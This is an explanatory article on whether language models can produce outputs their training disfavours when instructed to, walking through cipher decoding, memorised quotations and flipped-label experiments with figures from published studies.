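# Can language models override their learned output distributions when asked to?

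## What a learned output distribution is, and what overriding it means

A large language model continues a passage of text by computing a probability for every fragment that could come next, picking one, appending it and repeating. It learns to compute these probabilities by training on a large body of writing. The full set of probabilities for a given context is the model's output distribution.

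Most requests call for something that this distribution already favours, such as a summary that looks like other summaries. Others call for something it disfavours. The correct answer to a puzzle may be a string that hardly anyone writes. A user may give an old word a new meaning, forbid the bullet points that a chat model keeps producing, or want a choice that really is random. Overriding the learned distribution means getting the disfavoured output anyway, using methods available while the model is in use, without retraining it. Much of the interest in the question goes back to *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), in which McCoy, Yao and colleagues argued that being trained to predict the next word makes improbable answers harder for a model, though not impossible.

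### From logits to words

Models read and write in tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and it belongs to a fixed list, the vocabulary. The small research models that Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, examined have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. At every step the network produces one number for each token on the list, and this number is the token's logit. A logit can be negative or very large, so it is not yet a probability. The softmax function does the conversion. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which makes every result positive and makes them all add up to 1. If z(a) is the logit of token a, then

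p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(k)), with the sum running over every token k in the vocabulary.

The probability of a string shrinks quickly as the string gets longer, so researchers mostly work with its natural logarithm. A log probability of 0 means certainty, and each decrease of 1, called a nat, divides the probability by e. Log probabilities add where probabilities multiply, so the log probability of a sentence is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A sentence can therefore be much less likely than a more familiar one even though no single word in it looks strange. If each token in a twenty-token sentence is half a nat less likely than its counterpart in the familiar sentence, the whole sentence is 10 nats less likely, which makes it about 22,000 times less probable.

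The probabilities of two competing tokens, a and b, have the same denominator, which cancels when we divide one by the other. The logarithm of their ratio, called the log odds, is therefore the difference between their logits, z(a) − z(b). This difference does not depend on the logits of the tens of thousands of other tokens.

A decoding method then chooses a token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit, so the same prompt gives the same output each time. Sampling can be adjusted with the temperature, a positive number that divides all the logits before the softmax. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

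### A gap of five nats

Suppose a context ends with "The capital of France is", and the logit for "Paris" is 5 nats higher than the logit for "London". This figure is invented, and the gap in a real model may well be larger for a fact this well known. The odds of "Paris" over "London" are then e^5, or about 148 to 1. If a user adds an instruction to answer "London", the network recomputes all its logits for the longer context, and the gap changes by some amount, called the instruction's shift here. If we assume for simplicity that no other token has any real chance, the outcome depends on the shift as follows.

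| Shift towards London (nats) | Odds afterwards | Probability of London | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 148 to 1 for Paris | 0.7% | Paris |
| 2 | 20 to 1 for Paris | 4.7% | Paris |
| 4 | 2.7 to 1 for Paris | 27% | Paris |
| 6 | 2.7 to 1 for London | 73% | London |
| 10 | 148 to 1 for London | 99.3% | London |

The instruction has to move the log odds by more than 5 nats to change the greedy answer. A shift of 4 nats makes London forty times as probable as it was, but the greedy answer stays the same. With sampling at temperature 1, the same shift would make London roughly one answer in four. Two experimenters testing the same instruction on the same model can therefore disagree about whether it works if one counts greedy answers and the other measures log odds.

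Changing the temperature cannot put London ahead of Paris, because dividing all logits by the same positive number never changes their order. Doubling the temperature to 2 halves the gap to 2.5 nats and cuts the odds for Paris from 148 to 1 to about 12 to 1, so London will turn up more often, along with other unlikely tokens. Putting London first requires changing the logits so that London's is higher than Paris's.

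### Where the probabilities come from

The first and longest stage of training is pre-training. The model reads a stretch of text and predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The procedure minimises the loss, which is the average negative log probability of those tokens. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1 in 148, the loss on that token is about 5 nats. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 models were pre-trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. A model that has only been through this stage is called a base model. It continues documents, so when given a question, it may answer it, or it may write more questions if similar documents usually do.

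The models the public uses have also been through post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes its main ingredients. Developers fine-tune the base model on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, sometimes using human ratings and sometimes checking whether mathematics or code is correct. Post-training changes the base model's weights, and so it changes the output distribution. It gives instructions a strong and fairly dependable effect on the logits, but it also adds new preferences for some outputs over others.

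After training, a model's weights stay fixed, so its output distribution changes only with the context. If a prompt lists several words, each followed by its opposite, a capable model will give the opposite of the next word, even if nobody has stated the rule. Picking up a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. Reasoning models also add to the context themselves by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can make an answer that was improbable at the start very likely.

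"Override" is a slight misnomer, because an instruction is part of the context. A model that answers "London" when instructed to is still following the output distribution it computes for the full prompt, as it does with every output. The definition therefore has to be a comparison. An override takes place when an instruction, an example or another intervention at inference time (that is, during use) makes the model produce something that it would have disfavoured without that intervention. Showing that this happened requires a baseline, which is the same prompt without the instruction.

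### What the word "prior" covers

That baseline is called the prior. It is what the model would tend to output because of its training, before the instruction or evidence at hand affects it. The term comes from statistics, where Bayesian updating combines a prior with new evidence. In writing about language models, it refers to three things that are easily confused.

A model's "learned output distribution" can refer to different things. One is string frequency, or how common a piece of text is in general, regardless of the question. In this sense, a fluent sentence is more probable than the same words in scrambled order. Another is the default answer, the output that the model favours in a particular context. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) measures a prior of this sort as the probability that a reply opens with a given word when the prompt does not ban that word. A third is the habits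 that post-training adds, such as courteous openings, bulleted lists and closing offers of more help.

A model's default answer can be a string that is rare in text overall. "Ouagadougou" is rare in English, but after the words "The capital of Burkina Faso is", a competent model will give it nearly all the probability and give "Paris", a far more common string, almost none. An instruction to answer "Paris" would therefore ask for the more frequent string but go against the default answer. Habits learned in post-training are distinct from both frequency and default answers of this kind. Few web pages read like a chatbot's reply, so a base model should rarely favour that style in most contexts, while its post-trained version may have difficulty avoiding it. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) gives the everyday example of a user who strictly forbids bullet points but often gets them anyway. Running a base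 model and its post-trained version on the same prompt can isolate such habits, which measuring the chat model alone cannot do because its default answers reflect both pretraining and post-training.

### Four kinds of override

Requests that run against a prior differ in what they demand of the model, and success at one kind is weak evidence about another.

The simplest case to describe is an ordinary task whose correct answer is unlikely. For example, a user may ask for a list of words in reverse order. The rule is clear, but the correct output can be gibberish that the model would almost never produce otherwise.

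Giving a familiar word or label a new meaning poses a different problem. A prompt might redefine "up" to mean "down" for the length of a conversation, or assign the label "negative" to favourable reviews. The outputs are common words, so string frequency is no obstacle. The difficulty is that the model has to set aside the word's usual meaning every time the word comes up, even when the instruction is far back in the text.

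When a user asks a model to break a habit, the content can stay the same but the manner has to change. For example, the user may want the same advice without a list, or a direct answer without caveats. The habit can return at any point in a long reply, so one good opening sentence is weak evidence that the model has overridden it.

A request for a spread of answers differs from the other requests because no single output can satisfy it. If someone asks for a coin toss that lands heads 70% of the time, only many repeated runs can show whether the model complies. The target is a log odds of 0.85 nats in favour of heads. If the model starts with a preference of 5 nats for heads, the instruction has to shift the log odds by 4.15 nats towards tails, no more and no less. A shift of 6 nats, which is more than enough to change a single answer, would make tails the usual result. Greedy decoding cannot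 produce the requested spread from a repeated identical prompt, since it returns the same side each time.

### Three reasons why a model may fail

A model that fails to produce the requested output may lack the skill rather than be following its prior. Suppose a model makes mistakes when asked to reverse a list of words. A fair comparison is to give it the same instruction with lists of the same length whose correct reversal is an ordinary sentence. If it fails on those too, the improbability of the output doesn't explain the mistakes. If it fails only when the correct answer is gibberish, it has the skill, and the prior has outweighed the instruction.

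A model may also refuse the request. For example, it may refuse to give a false dosage for a real medicine, because developers deliberately reward such refusals in post-training. A refusal typically includes an explanation or offers an alternative, whereas a model that failed to override its learned distribution would give the familiar answer without acknowledging that the user had asked for a different one.

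A model fails to override its prior, in the sense used here, only when it has the skill to follow the instruction but the prior still determines the output. Lack of skill and strength of prior often act together, because a half-learned skill makes the correct answer only slightly more likely than the alternatives, and even a modest prior can reverse that. Refusals are also hard to classify. Mechanically, a refusal is another habit from post-training, and nothing in the logits distinguishes it from a habit of using bullet points. The difference is that developers intend refusals, unlike bullet points, to persist against a user's instruction. A test that counts refusals as inability will make models look less steerable than they are.

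### An easy case

A current chat model will say that the capital of France is London if told to do so for a game. This meets every condition in the definition of an override: the default answer was Paris by a wide margin, only the instruction changed, and the greedy output flipped. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du et al., 2024) uses the same two cities. Its prompt contains the false sentence, and a further instruction determines whether the correct reply is London or Paris. Explicit reasoning doesn't prevent an override either. In an example from *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025), a reasoning model that has permission to lie or to be honest deliberates and then affirms that Castries, the capital of Saint Lucia, is a city in Brazil.

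A ten-second demonstration shows that "models cannot output unlikely text" is too strong. But this case is easy for reasons that do not apply to every other case. The instruction contains the word that the model has to produce, so the model can copy it. The reply is only a word or a short sentence, so the model has little chance to return to its usual answer. Pre-training text also contains a lot of games, fiction and quoted falsehoods, in which a sentence like this one is normal.

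A small change to the request removes most of that help. If the user asks for the capital of France but forbids the word "Paris", the prompt contains the unwanted word and no replacement, so the model has to find an acceptable answer. Rana tested one 7-billion-parameter model and found that such bans often failed when the forbidden word was the strong default. The two requests concern the same fact and the same prior, but the prompts shift the log odds by different amounts. The yes-or-no question therefore becomes one of when an override succeeds, how reliably it does so over many attempts, how many examples or reasoning tokens it needs, and how much it reduces accuracy elsewhere in the reply.

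## Correct answers that are unlikely strings

The rule for reversing a list of words is the same whether the result is an ordinary sentence or gibberish, so a system that simply applied the rule would do equally well in both cases. Based on how language models learn, McCoy and colleagues predicted in 2023 that the models would do worse when the answer is gibberish.

### The argument from next-word prediction

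Suppose a model has to decode a message. In terms of probability, the task is to find the output that is most probable given the input, and Bayes' rule splits this probability into two factors:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

P(input | output) is the likelihood, which measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message. P(output) is the prior, here the frequency of the string. In a task with one right answer, the prior should make no difference, because every other candidate has a likelihood of zero. But a neural network usually assigns near misses a little likelihood, so the prior can affect the answer. In log odds, the two factors add. To use invented figures, if the coded message favours the right word over a wrong one by 6 nats, and ordinary usage favours the wrong word by 8, the wrong word wins by 2.

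McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should behave roughly as if it computed the two factors separately. In these terms, a half-learned skill is a vague likelihood, so the prior has more influence on the answer. If a model understood the task perfectly, the prior would have no effect.

*Embers of Autoregression* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks: shift ciphers, a keyboard cipher, Pig Latin, reversing a list of words, swapping each article with the word before it, forming acronyms, counting, sorting, multiplication, applying a linear function and recalling the birthdays of public figures. The tasks that use whole sentences had three sets of them: likely, medium and unlikely. The likely sentences came from Global Voices, a news site. For the medium set, RoBERTa, another language model, replaced some of the words with grammatical but improbable ones of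 the same length. The unlikely sentences were the medium ones with all but the first and last words shuffled. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

In the best-known result, GPT-4 decoded messages written in rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. It decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was a shuffled sentence. The coded inputs were about equally improbable in every set of messages, so the difference has to come from the output. When the task was to reverse a list of words, GPT-4 scored 97% on likely answers and 53% on unlikely ones.

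The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Across five tasks, the effect was statistically significant for every model, except that Gemini could not decode the cipher at all and Claude 3 formed likely and unlikely acronyms about equally well. GPT-4's accuracy at swapping articles fell from 83% on likely sentences to 2% on unlikely ones.

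### One cipher item

Shuffled sentences are strange in many ways at once, so McCoy and colleagues also ran a test in which only one word was odd. They took likely sentences and replaced one word by hand with a similar-looking word that was grammatical but unexpected, as in "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?"

The rot-13 message "Ner gurl abj ohvyqvat n oevqtr bs gurve bjy?" decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" Moving each letter of the last word back 13 places turns b into o, j into w, and y into l. The word is unambiguous, since "own" would have been "bja" in the cipher. GPT-4 decoded the rest of the sentence correctly but wrote "own" instead of "owl".

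Likewise, "chanted" became "changed" and "otters" became "others". Both GPT models gave the wrong but more probable word more often than the right one. General confusion is a poor explanation for these errors, because the experimenters had predicted which wrong word would appear. The tendency is useful when the odd word is a typing error.

GPT-4 makes different errors on rarer ciphers. It got at least half of the messages right with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are the most common in web text, and fewer than 3% with any other shift. With a shift of 10, its answers were on average 68.4 single-character edits away from the correct ones, compared with 3.4 for rot-13. Some were famous quotations, such as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy, which it gave for a message about a doctor of humanities. GPT-4 evidently lacked the skill to decode these messages and produced probable text instead, so a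 low score on a rare cipher isn't evidence about whether a model can override its learned distribution.

The 13% accuracy on unlikely rot-13 sentences is better evidence, since the same model could decode half of the likely ones. But a model that only partly knows the cipher can decode some letters and guess the rest of a likely sentence, so the 51% may overstate its skill, while the 13% understates it.

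### Written steps and final answers

We can tell how much of the score is guesswork only if we know what the model decoded before it settled on an answer. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4 decode single words in writing, one letter at a time. Every word had seven letters and two tokens, so the unlikely words did not break into more pieces than the likely ones. The words ranged from "mariner" and "shrines" to strings like "xcbrouw". Without written steps, GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts. With them, it averaged 32%, and its accuracy on rot-13 fell from 70% for the most likely words to 26% for the least likely.

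Comparing the letters GPT-4 wrote with its final answers is more informative than these totals. With a shift of 4, it wrote all the letters correctly for 26 of 100 likely words and 21 of 100 unlikely ones, so it applied the cipher about equally well in both groups. Yet its final answer was right for 53 of the likely words and only 8 of the unlikely ones. It reached the right answer despite incorrect letters for 34 likely words but only one unlikely word, and it gave a wrong answer for 14 of the 21 unlikely words whose letters it had written correctly. Prabhakar and colleagues illustrate this error with a model that writes S, T, A, Z and then concludes that the word is STAY.

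These counts are small, but they show that GPT-4 failed at the last step. In the faultless cases, it only had to join letters already in its context, yet it produced something else in two thirds of them. The counts also show that the gap between likely and unlikely answers has two sources, because the prior raised the score on likely answers well above the model's skill and lowered the score on unlikely ones below it. Both effects may well be present in McCoy and colleagues' 51% and 13%.

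In another condition, GPT-4 performed the equivalent task on sequences of numbers with nearly perfect accuracy. Prabhakar and colleagues take this as proof that the model could do the reasoning the cipher requires. The number task is slightly easier than the cipher, though, because it doesn't require converting between letters and their positions in the alphabet. When the prompt kept the letters but supplied a conversion table and asked for arithmetic, GPT-4 did better than with letters alone, but its accuracy still peaked at the familiar shift of 13.

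When Prabhakar and colleagues told GPT-4 to go through the same steps but print an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, accuracy fell to about the level it had without any steps. The improvement therefore came from writing out the letters, which later tokens depend on. Even with those letters in the context, GPT-4's prior could still lead it to give a more probable string than the correct one at the last step.

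### A model trained to reason

GPT-4 was prompted to write out its steps, whereas OpenAI's o1 learned through reinforcement learning to produce a long hidden chain of thought before every answer. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the original study on the September 2024 preview version of o1.

o1 improved most on unusual versions of familiar tasks. GPT-4 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 76% accuracy and from the second letters with 3%, while o1 scored 100% and 99.9%. o1 also decoded ciphers with a shift of 12 about as well as rot-13 when the answers were likely sentences. The gaps came back when the experimenters made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list better into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also did worse with a shift of 12 than with rot-13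 when the answers were less likely.

Output probability still affected o1's accuracy in all four tasks that McCoy and colleagues used to test for the effect. In the cipher task, o1 was right 92% of the time when the answers were most likely and 47% of the time when they were least likely. Training for reasoning raised both scores far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them was 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

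OpenAI hides the text of o1's reasoning but reports its length in tokens, which gives a second measure of difficulty. In all four tasks, o1 tended to use more reasoning tokens when the correct answer was unlikely. It also used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, even though it made almost no mistakes on either. Training frequencies can therefore affect how much computation a model uses even when its accuracy is nearly perfect.

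McCoy and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the remaining bias. It may enter whenever the model generates text, including its hidden reasoning. Or it may enter when the model selects one of several lines of reasoning, if a line seems more plausible because it leads to a familiar-looking answer.

So o1 still showed the effect on these tasks. But the preview version is now two years old, and its error rates are a poor guide to those of reasoning models in 2026. These newer models may get every rot-13 item right, in which case only token counts or harder items could still reveal an effect.

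Running a program can also help. McCoy and colleagues noticed informally that a version of GPT-4 that could execute code did much better on their tasks. The program applies the rule exactly, so the model only has to copy the result. However, separate research had found that models sometimes make errors when copying, too.

### Famous quotations with a new ending

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the eleven winners, chosen from 99 submissions. In one winning task, the model must repeat a sentence exactly, including a typo such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually reproduced the typo, while larger ones corrected it more often. Some post-trained model families showed this problem more strongly than base models did.

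In the memo trap, another winner, the model has to give a familiar saying an unfamiliar ending. One prompt is an instruction to write a quote that ends in the word "heavy", followed by the beginning "Absence makes the heart grow". The scorers compared the probability of "heavy" with the probability of "fonder", so random guessing would give 50%. The task has 936 such items, and human annotators chose the intended answer every time on a sample of them. Most model families got steadily worse with size. GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

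This looks very similar to the request to name London as the capital of France, since the instruction again contains the word that the model has to produce. One difference is that the default is stronger here, because a proverb leaves almost no doubt about its last word. Another is that most of the models in the contest were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. That lack of training can't fully explain the results, because an early post-trained version of GPT-4 also scored below chance. However, McKenzie and colleagues received the GPT-4 results privately and knew nothing more about the two versions. They suggest that larger models rely more on their pre-training and less on the prompt.

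The downward trend later partly reversed. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the contest's tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. The table gives the models' accuracies on the memo trap task. The two columns that include a solved example use the same example.

| PaLM size (parameters) | Instruction only | With one solved example | With one example and written reasoning |
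|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 54.6% | 55.1% | 4.5% |
| 8 billion | 33.5% | 53.1% | 77.1% |
| 62 billion | 31.0% | 69.7% | 90.4% |
| 540 billion | 40.2% | 65.9% | 82.5% |

Wei and colleagues describe the results in the "instruction only" column as U-shaped. Accuracy rises again at the largest size, but only to 40.2%, which is below both chance and the smallest model's score. They tentatively suggest that each item contains an easier task, reciting the quotation, alongside the intended one. In this account, small models can do neither, medium-sized models can only recite, and large enough models begin to follow the instruction. The PaLM results are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it.

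Changing the prompt raised accuracy much more than increasing the model's size did. A single solved example raised the largest model's accuracy by about 26 points, and written reasoning added another 17. The scores with reasoning come from free generation, where the model has to produce the exact answer, so the chance level there is not 50%. The smallest model probably scored only 4.5% because it could not carry out written reasoning at all. PaLM and the GPT-4 of early 2023 are old models, so these scores don't measure what current assistants can do. They do show that a model can assign more probability to the memorised word than to the one it has been told to use, and that one example can reverse this.

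### Was the right answer there all along?

If one example or one extra instruction is enough to get the right answer, perhaps the model had already worked it out and the prior kept it from the output. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, tested this idea on the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, whose weights are public. Their three tasks were counting a row of identical letters, decoding a cipher and forming acronyms.

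A real response to one of their cipher items shows the STAZ error. The coded word was "jogjefm", with a shift of 1. Llama 3 correctly wrote out the letters i, n, f, i, d, e, l but then answered "infield". The first token of "infidel" is "inf", but the model produced the more probable token "in" and continued from there.

Zhang and colleagues compared the unchanged model with the same model given an added instruction and with versions they fine-tuned on each task.

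| Condition | Counting | Cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Added instruction | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuning, whole model | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning, best single layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The added instruction was "do not rely on your prior knowledge", with "on the output" attached in the cipher task. It contains no information about how to count or which letters to join, yet accuracy rose by 38 points in counting and 34 in acronyms. This suggests the model was already able to solve many of the items it got wrong with the ordinary prompt. However, Zhang and colleagues compared the instruction with no instruction, not with a neutral sentence, so it may have worked by changing how the model set out its answer rather than by weakening the prior. In the cipher task, accuracy rose by only 2.6 points, which is within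 the range of chance if we treat the two runs as independent samples.

#### Looking inside the layers

Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens to find where the prior acts. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, each of which updates a vector, or long list of numbers, for every token position. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector into logits. The logit lens applies this matrix to the vector from an earlier layer, as if the network had stopped there, which gives a rough picture of which tokens that layer makes most likely.

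To measure the prior, the researchers gave the model a prompt much like the cipher prompt, but told it to guess the answer before it had seen any coded text. They recorded the logits for the first tokens of thousands of seven-letter words. Then they gave the model the real cipher problems and checked, layer by layer, whether the tokens ranked in a similar order. In most layers, the ranking correlated with the prior on either nearly all questions or almost none. This suggests that the prior's influence is concentrated in certain layers. The analysis measured only resemblance to the prior, so it does not show that the remaining layers contain the right answer.

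A more direct attempt to find the answer failed. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe, a small network that predicts the answer from the model's internal vectors. It seemed to work when they split the questions at random into training and test sets, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero when they split them so that the two sets shared no answer tokens. If 43 was an answer in the test, for example, the probe had not been trained on any row of 43 letters. The probe had memorised which vectors went with which answers instead of learning a general pattern. The fine-tuned models in the table passed the same stricter test.

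Two attempts to remove the prior by simple arithmetic on the model's vectors also did poorly. Both assume that the prior's influence lies along a single direction, which one can push against or delete. For the first, Zhang and colleagues used the direction that, according to Minder and colleagues, controls whether a model follows its context or its prior knowledge. Accuracy was 9.5% in counting and 3.9% in acronyms, both lower than with no intervention. For the second, they estimated a direction that tracks how common each token is in web text and prevented the model from using it. Acronym accuracy fell to 6.7%, but counting accuracy rose to 19.8%, clearly above the unchanged model's 11.5%. Zhang and colleagues still count this method as a failure. They give no cipher results for either method.

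They conclude that the model encodes the prior in too complex a way for linear methods. The results also fit a narrower explanation, that a direction for accepting a stated fact, or for how common a token is, may be the wrong one for the expectation that seven letters will spell a word.

#### What fine-tuning may have taught

Zhang and colleagues infer from the high scores after fine-tuning that Llama 3 already encoded what it needed, and that the training mostly removed the prior's interference. But fine-tuning could instead have taught the skill, since they trained on 2,000 to 8,000 examples per task for 50 passes. Keeping the training and test answers separate rules out memorised answers, but not a newly learned procedure. A cipher with a shift of 1 is a table of 26 letter pairs, which a model can learn from words that never appear in the test. Taking the first letter of each word is an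 equally general rule, so a model could learn it the same way.

The reply relies on two control tasks, multiplying two three-digit numbers and writing a given letter a given number of times. The prior should hardly matter in these tasks, because all the correct answers are rare as text and the prior doesn't strongly favour any of them. Fine-tuning improved performance on these tasks much less than on the other three. The argument is that if fine-tuning worked mainly by teaching skills, it should have helped here too.

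The argument has some force, but multiplication is a weak control. Multiplying three-digit numbers takes many intermediate steps and taking initials takes hardly any, so we should expect a smaller gain on multiplication whichever account is right. Writing out letters is a closer match because it is counting in reverse, though the possible gain also depends on how well the model did before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues accept that the training taught the model something, because the control tasks improved too. They also point out that, when counting, the fine-tuned model no longer did best on multiples of ten and instead did worse as the rows got longer. A model that had only just learned to count would show the same pattern. A better test would be to fine-tune the model on an equally simple rule that it could not have met before. If it reached 99% just as quickly, high scores after fine-tuning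 would be no evidence of prior ability.

The evidence that involves no change to the weights is more convincing. In counting and acronyms, adding one sentence to the prompt led the model to give correct answers it had otherwise missed, and in the cipher task at least some wrong answers came directly after the correct letters. This supports a partial version of the claim, that the model has the right answer available on many of the items it gets wrong. The further rise in acronym accuracy with fine-tuning, from 46.3% to 99.9%, could come from the removal of interference, new learning or both. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so it is not an override at inference time. For a user of Llama 3 8B who can change only the prompt, the relevant results are those with the added instruction, which still left about half of the counting and acronym items and two thirds of the ciphers wrong.

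## Familiar words and labels given new meanings

A model has to set aside the usual meaning of a familiar word or label to adopt a new one, even though the usual meaning still holds outside the conversation. A user can convey the new meaning through examples or state it outright, and these two methods have given rather different results in experiments.

### Labels flipped by example

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, tested whether examples alone can get a model to swap the meanings of two labels. For film reviews, their prompt contained 16 favourable reviews marked "negative" and 16 unfavourable ones marked "positive", followed by a new review for the model to label. The prompt didn't explain the reversal, so the model had to infer it. They used 100 test items from each of six two-label datasets, for tasks such as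 judging sentiment, spotting duplicate questions and detecting hate speech.

The test items kept their true labels, so low scores mean success. A model that ignores the examples and labels everything correctly scores 100%, guessing gives 50%, and a perfect override gives 0%. In practice, a model that reverses all its answers would score somewhat above 0%, because reversing a wrong answer gives the true label. For example, a model that scores 80% with normal examples would score 20%.

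OpenAI's text-davinci-002, an early model trained to follow instructions, fell from 90.3% accuracy with normal examples to 22.5% with flipped ones. Complete reversal would have left it at 9.7%, so it adopted the new labels on most items but not all. Google's PaLM got as low as 31%. The GPT-3 models, the largest of which has 175 billion parameters, fell only to about 50%, which means they stopped using the labels normally but didn't adopt the flipped meanings. Small models hardly changed their answers. Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a label's meaning emerges with scale, even though larger models presumably have stronger priors. Larger models had mostly done worse on the memo trap, but that prompt gave a single instruction instead of 32 examples.

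Instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, weakened PaLM's ability to follow flipped labels. None of the tuned versions, called Flan-PaLM, fell below 50% accuracy on the original labels, even when every example had a flipped label. Yet when the labels were the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", Flan-PaLM learned from the examples better than PaLM did, by 9.6 percentage points at the smallest size. Tuning evidently made the models better at picking up patterns but also made them rely more on what the label words mean, probably because the tuning data used ordinary labels whose usual meanings always pointed to the right answer.

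The result may be specific to the Flan recipe, because text-davinci-002 had also learned to follow instructions and it reversed its labels more fully than any version of PaLM. Jerry Wei and colleagues did not compare it with GPT-3 because they could not tell what else OpenAI had changed between the two.

#### Training on arbitrary symbols

If ordinary labels in the tuning data caused the problem, replacing them should help. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) further fine-tuned Flan-PaLM on 22 datasets. They removed the instructions and replaced each label with an arbitrary number, word or string of letters from a pool of about 30,000. The model could solve a task only by working out from the examples which symbol went with which kind of text. The training data contained no flipped labels.

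They then tested the models on flipped labels, this time reversing the labels of the test items too, so that a perfect override would score 100%. Symbol tuning raised accuracy by 26.5 points in the smallest model, 33.7 in the medium one and 34.0 in the largest. But the models had started far below chance, and these gains brought them on average only to about chance, though they did much better on a few datasets. Symbol tuning therefore restored the ability to follow flipped labels only to roughly the level of the original PaLM, or slightly above it. The prompts had only four examples of each class, which may have kept the scores down.

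Symbol tuning also made the smallest model 6.3 points worse on ordinary tasks with instructions and normal labels, possibly because the model had overfitted to the symbols. Symbol tuning makes it easier to override a model's learned behavior later with examples, but like any fine-tuning, it is not itself an override.

#### Many more examples

Another option is to leave the weights unchanged and lengthen the prompt. Agarwal and colleagues (2024), who studied prompts with up to hundreds of examples or more, used a flipped-label test with financial sentences and three possible labels. The third label makes the test stricter, since a model that merely stops following the normal labels will not choose the flipped ones half the time. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) includes a version of the same test, in which the model came to prefer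 the flipped labels but needed substantially more examples than it needed to adopt a persona.

### A rate that cannot rise above zero

PaLM and text-davinci-002 date from 2022, and later work on flipped labels has turned to small open models. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight such models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that, at these sizes, a few examples cannot override what a label means. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero across thousands of predictions.

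The rate counts predictions that match both the true label and the label that the flipped examples call for. The flipped label always differs from the true one, and the model gives only one label per item, so no prediction can match both. The rate is therefore zero by definition whatever the models do, even if they reverse every label perfectly.

Krishna Kumar's other measurements are informative. The table gives some of them for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The last three columns are for prompts with eight examples.

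| Dataset (number of labels) | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, normal examples | Accuracy, flipped examples | Match with flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews (2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| IMDB, film reviews (2) | 92.4% | 93.7% | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| MRPC, paraphrases (2) | 69.2% | 64.6% | 44.7% | 55.3% |
| QQP, duplicate questions (2) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% | 28.4% |
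| MNLI, inference (3) | 60.9% | 77.6% | 58.9% | 27.0% |

On film reviews, eight flipped examples were enough to bring accuracy down from over 90% to near chance, but agreement with the flipped labels also reached only near chance (51.6% and 52.6%). The examples therefore weakened the prior a great deal, but the model did not reliably adopt the new meaning. The figures are averages over five random draws of examples, so a result near 50% could come from guessing or from a model that reverses its labels with some sets of examples and not with others.

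The experiment made an override harder in two ways. Every prompt kept an ordinary instruction to classify the review's sentiment, which the flipped examples contradicted. The experiment also stopped at eight examples, a quarter of the number used for two-label tasks in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, while the effect was still growing. One flipped example lowered accuracy on film reviews by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. The results cover only small models given at most eight examples, so they don't show what thirty or three hundred would do.

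Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, gave seven models of only about 1 billion parameters up to 32 examples that consistently mapped each correct answer to a wrong one. All seven models improved at giving the new answer, and most improved more as the number of examples grew. The researchers take this as evidence that even models of this size can learn associations that contradict their training. However, they measured improvement over a prompt without examples, where a model that labels correctly will score very low against flipped labels. A rise from 20% to 50% would count as a large gain, but a model could achieve it by guessing. The result is a reason to doubt that small models are completely rigid, but it doesn't establish that they reverse their labels.

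### Stating the new meaning

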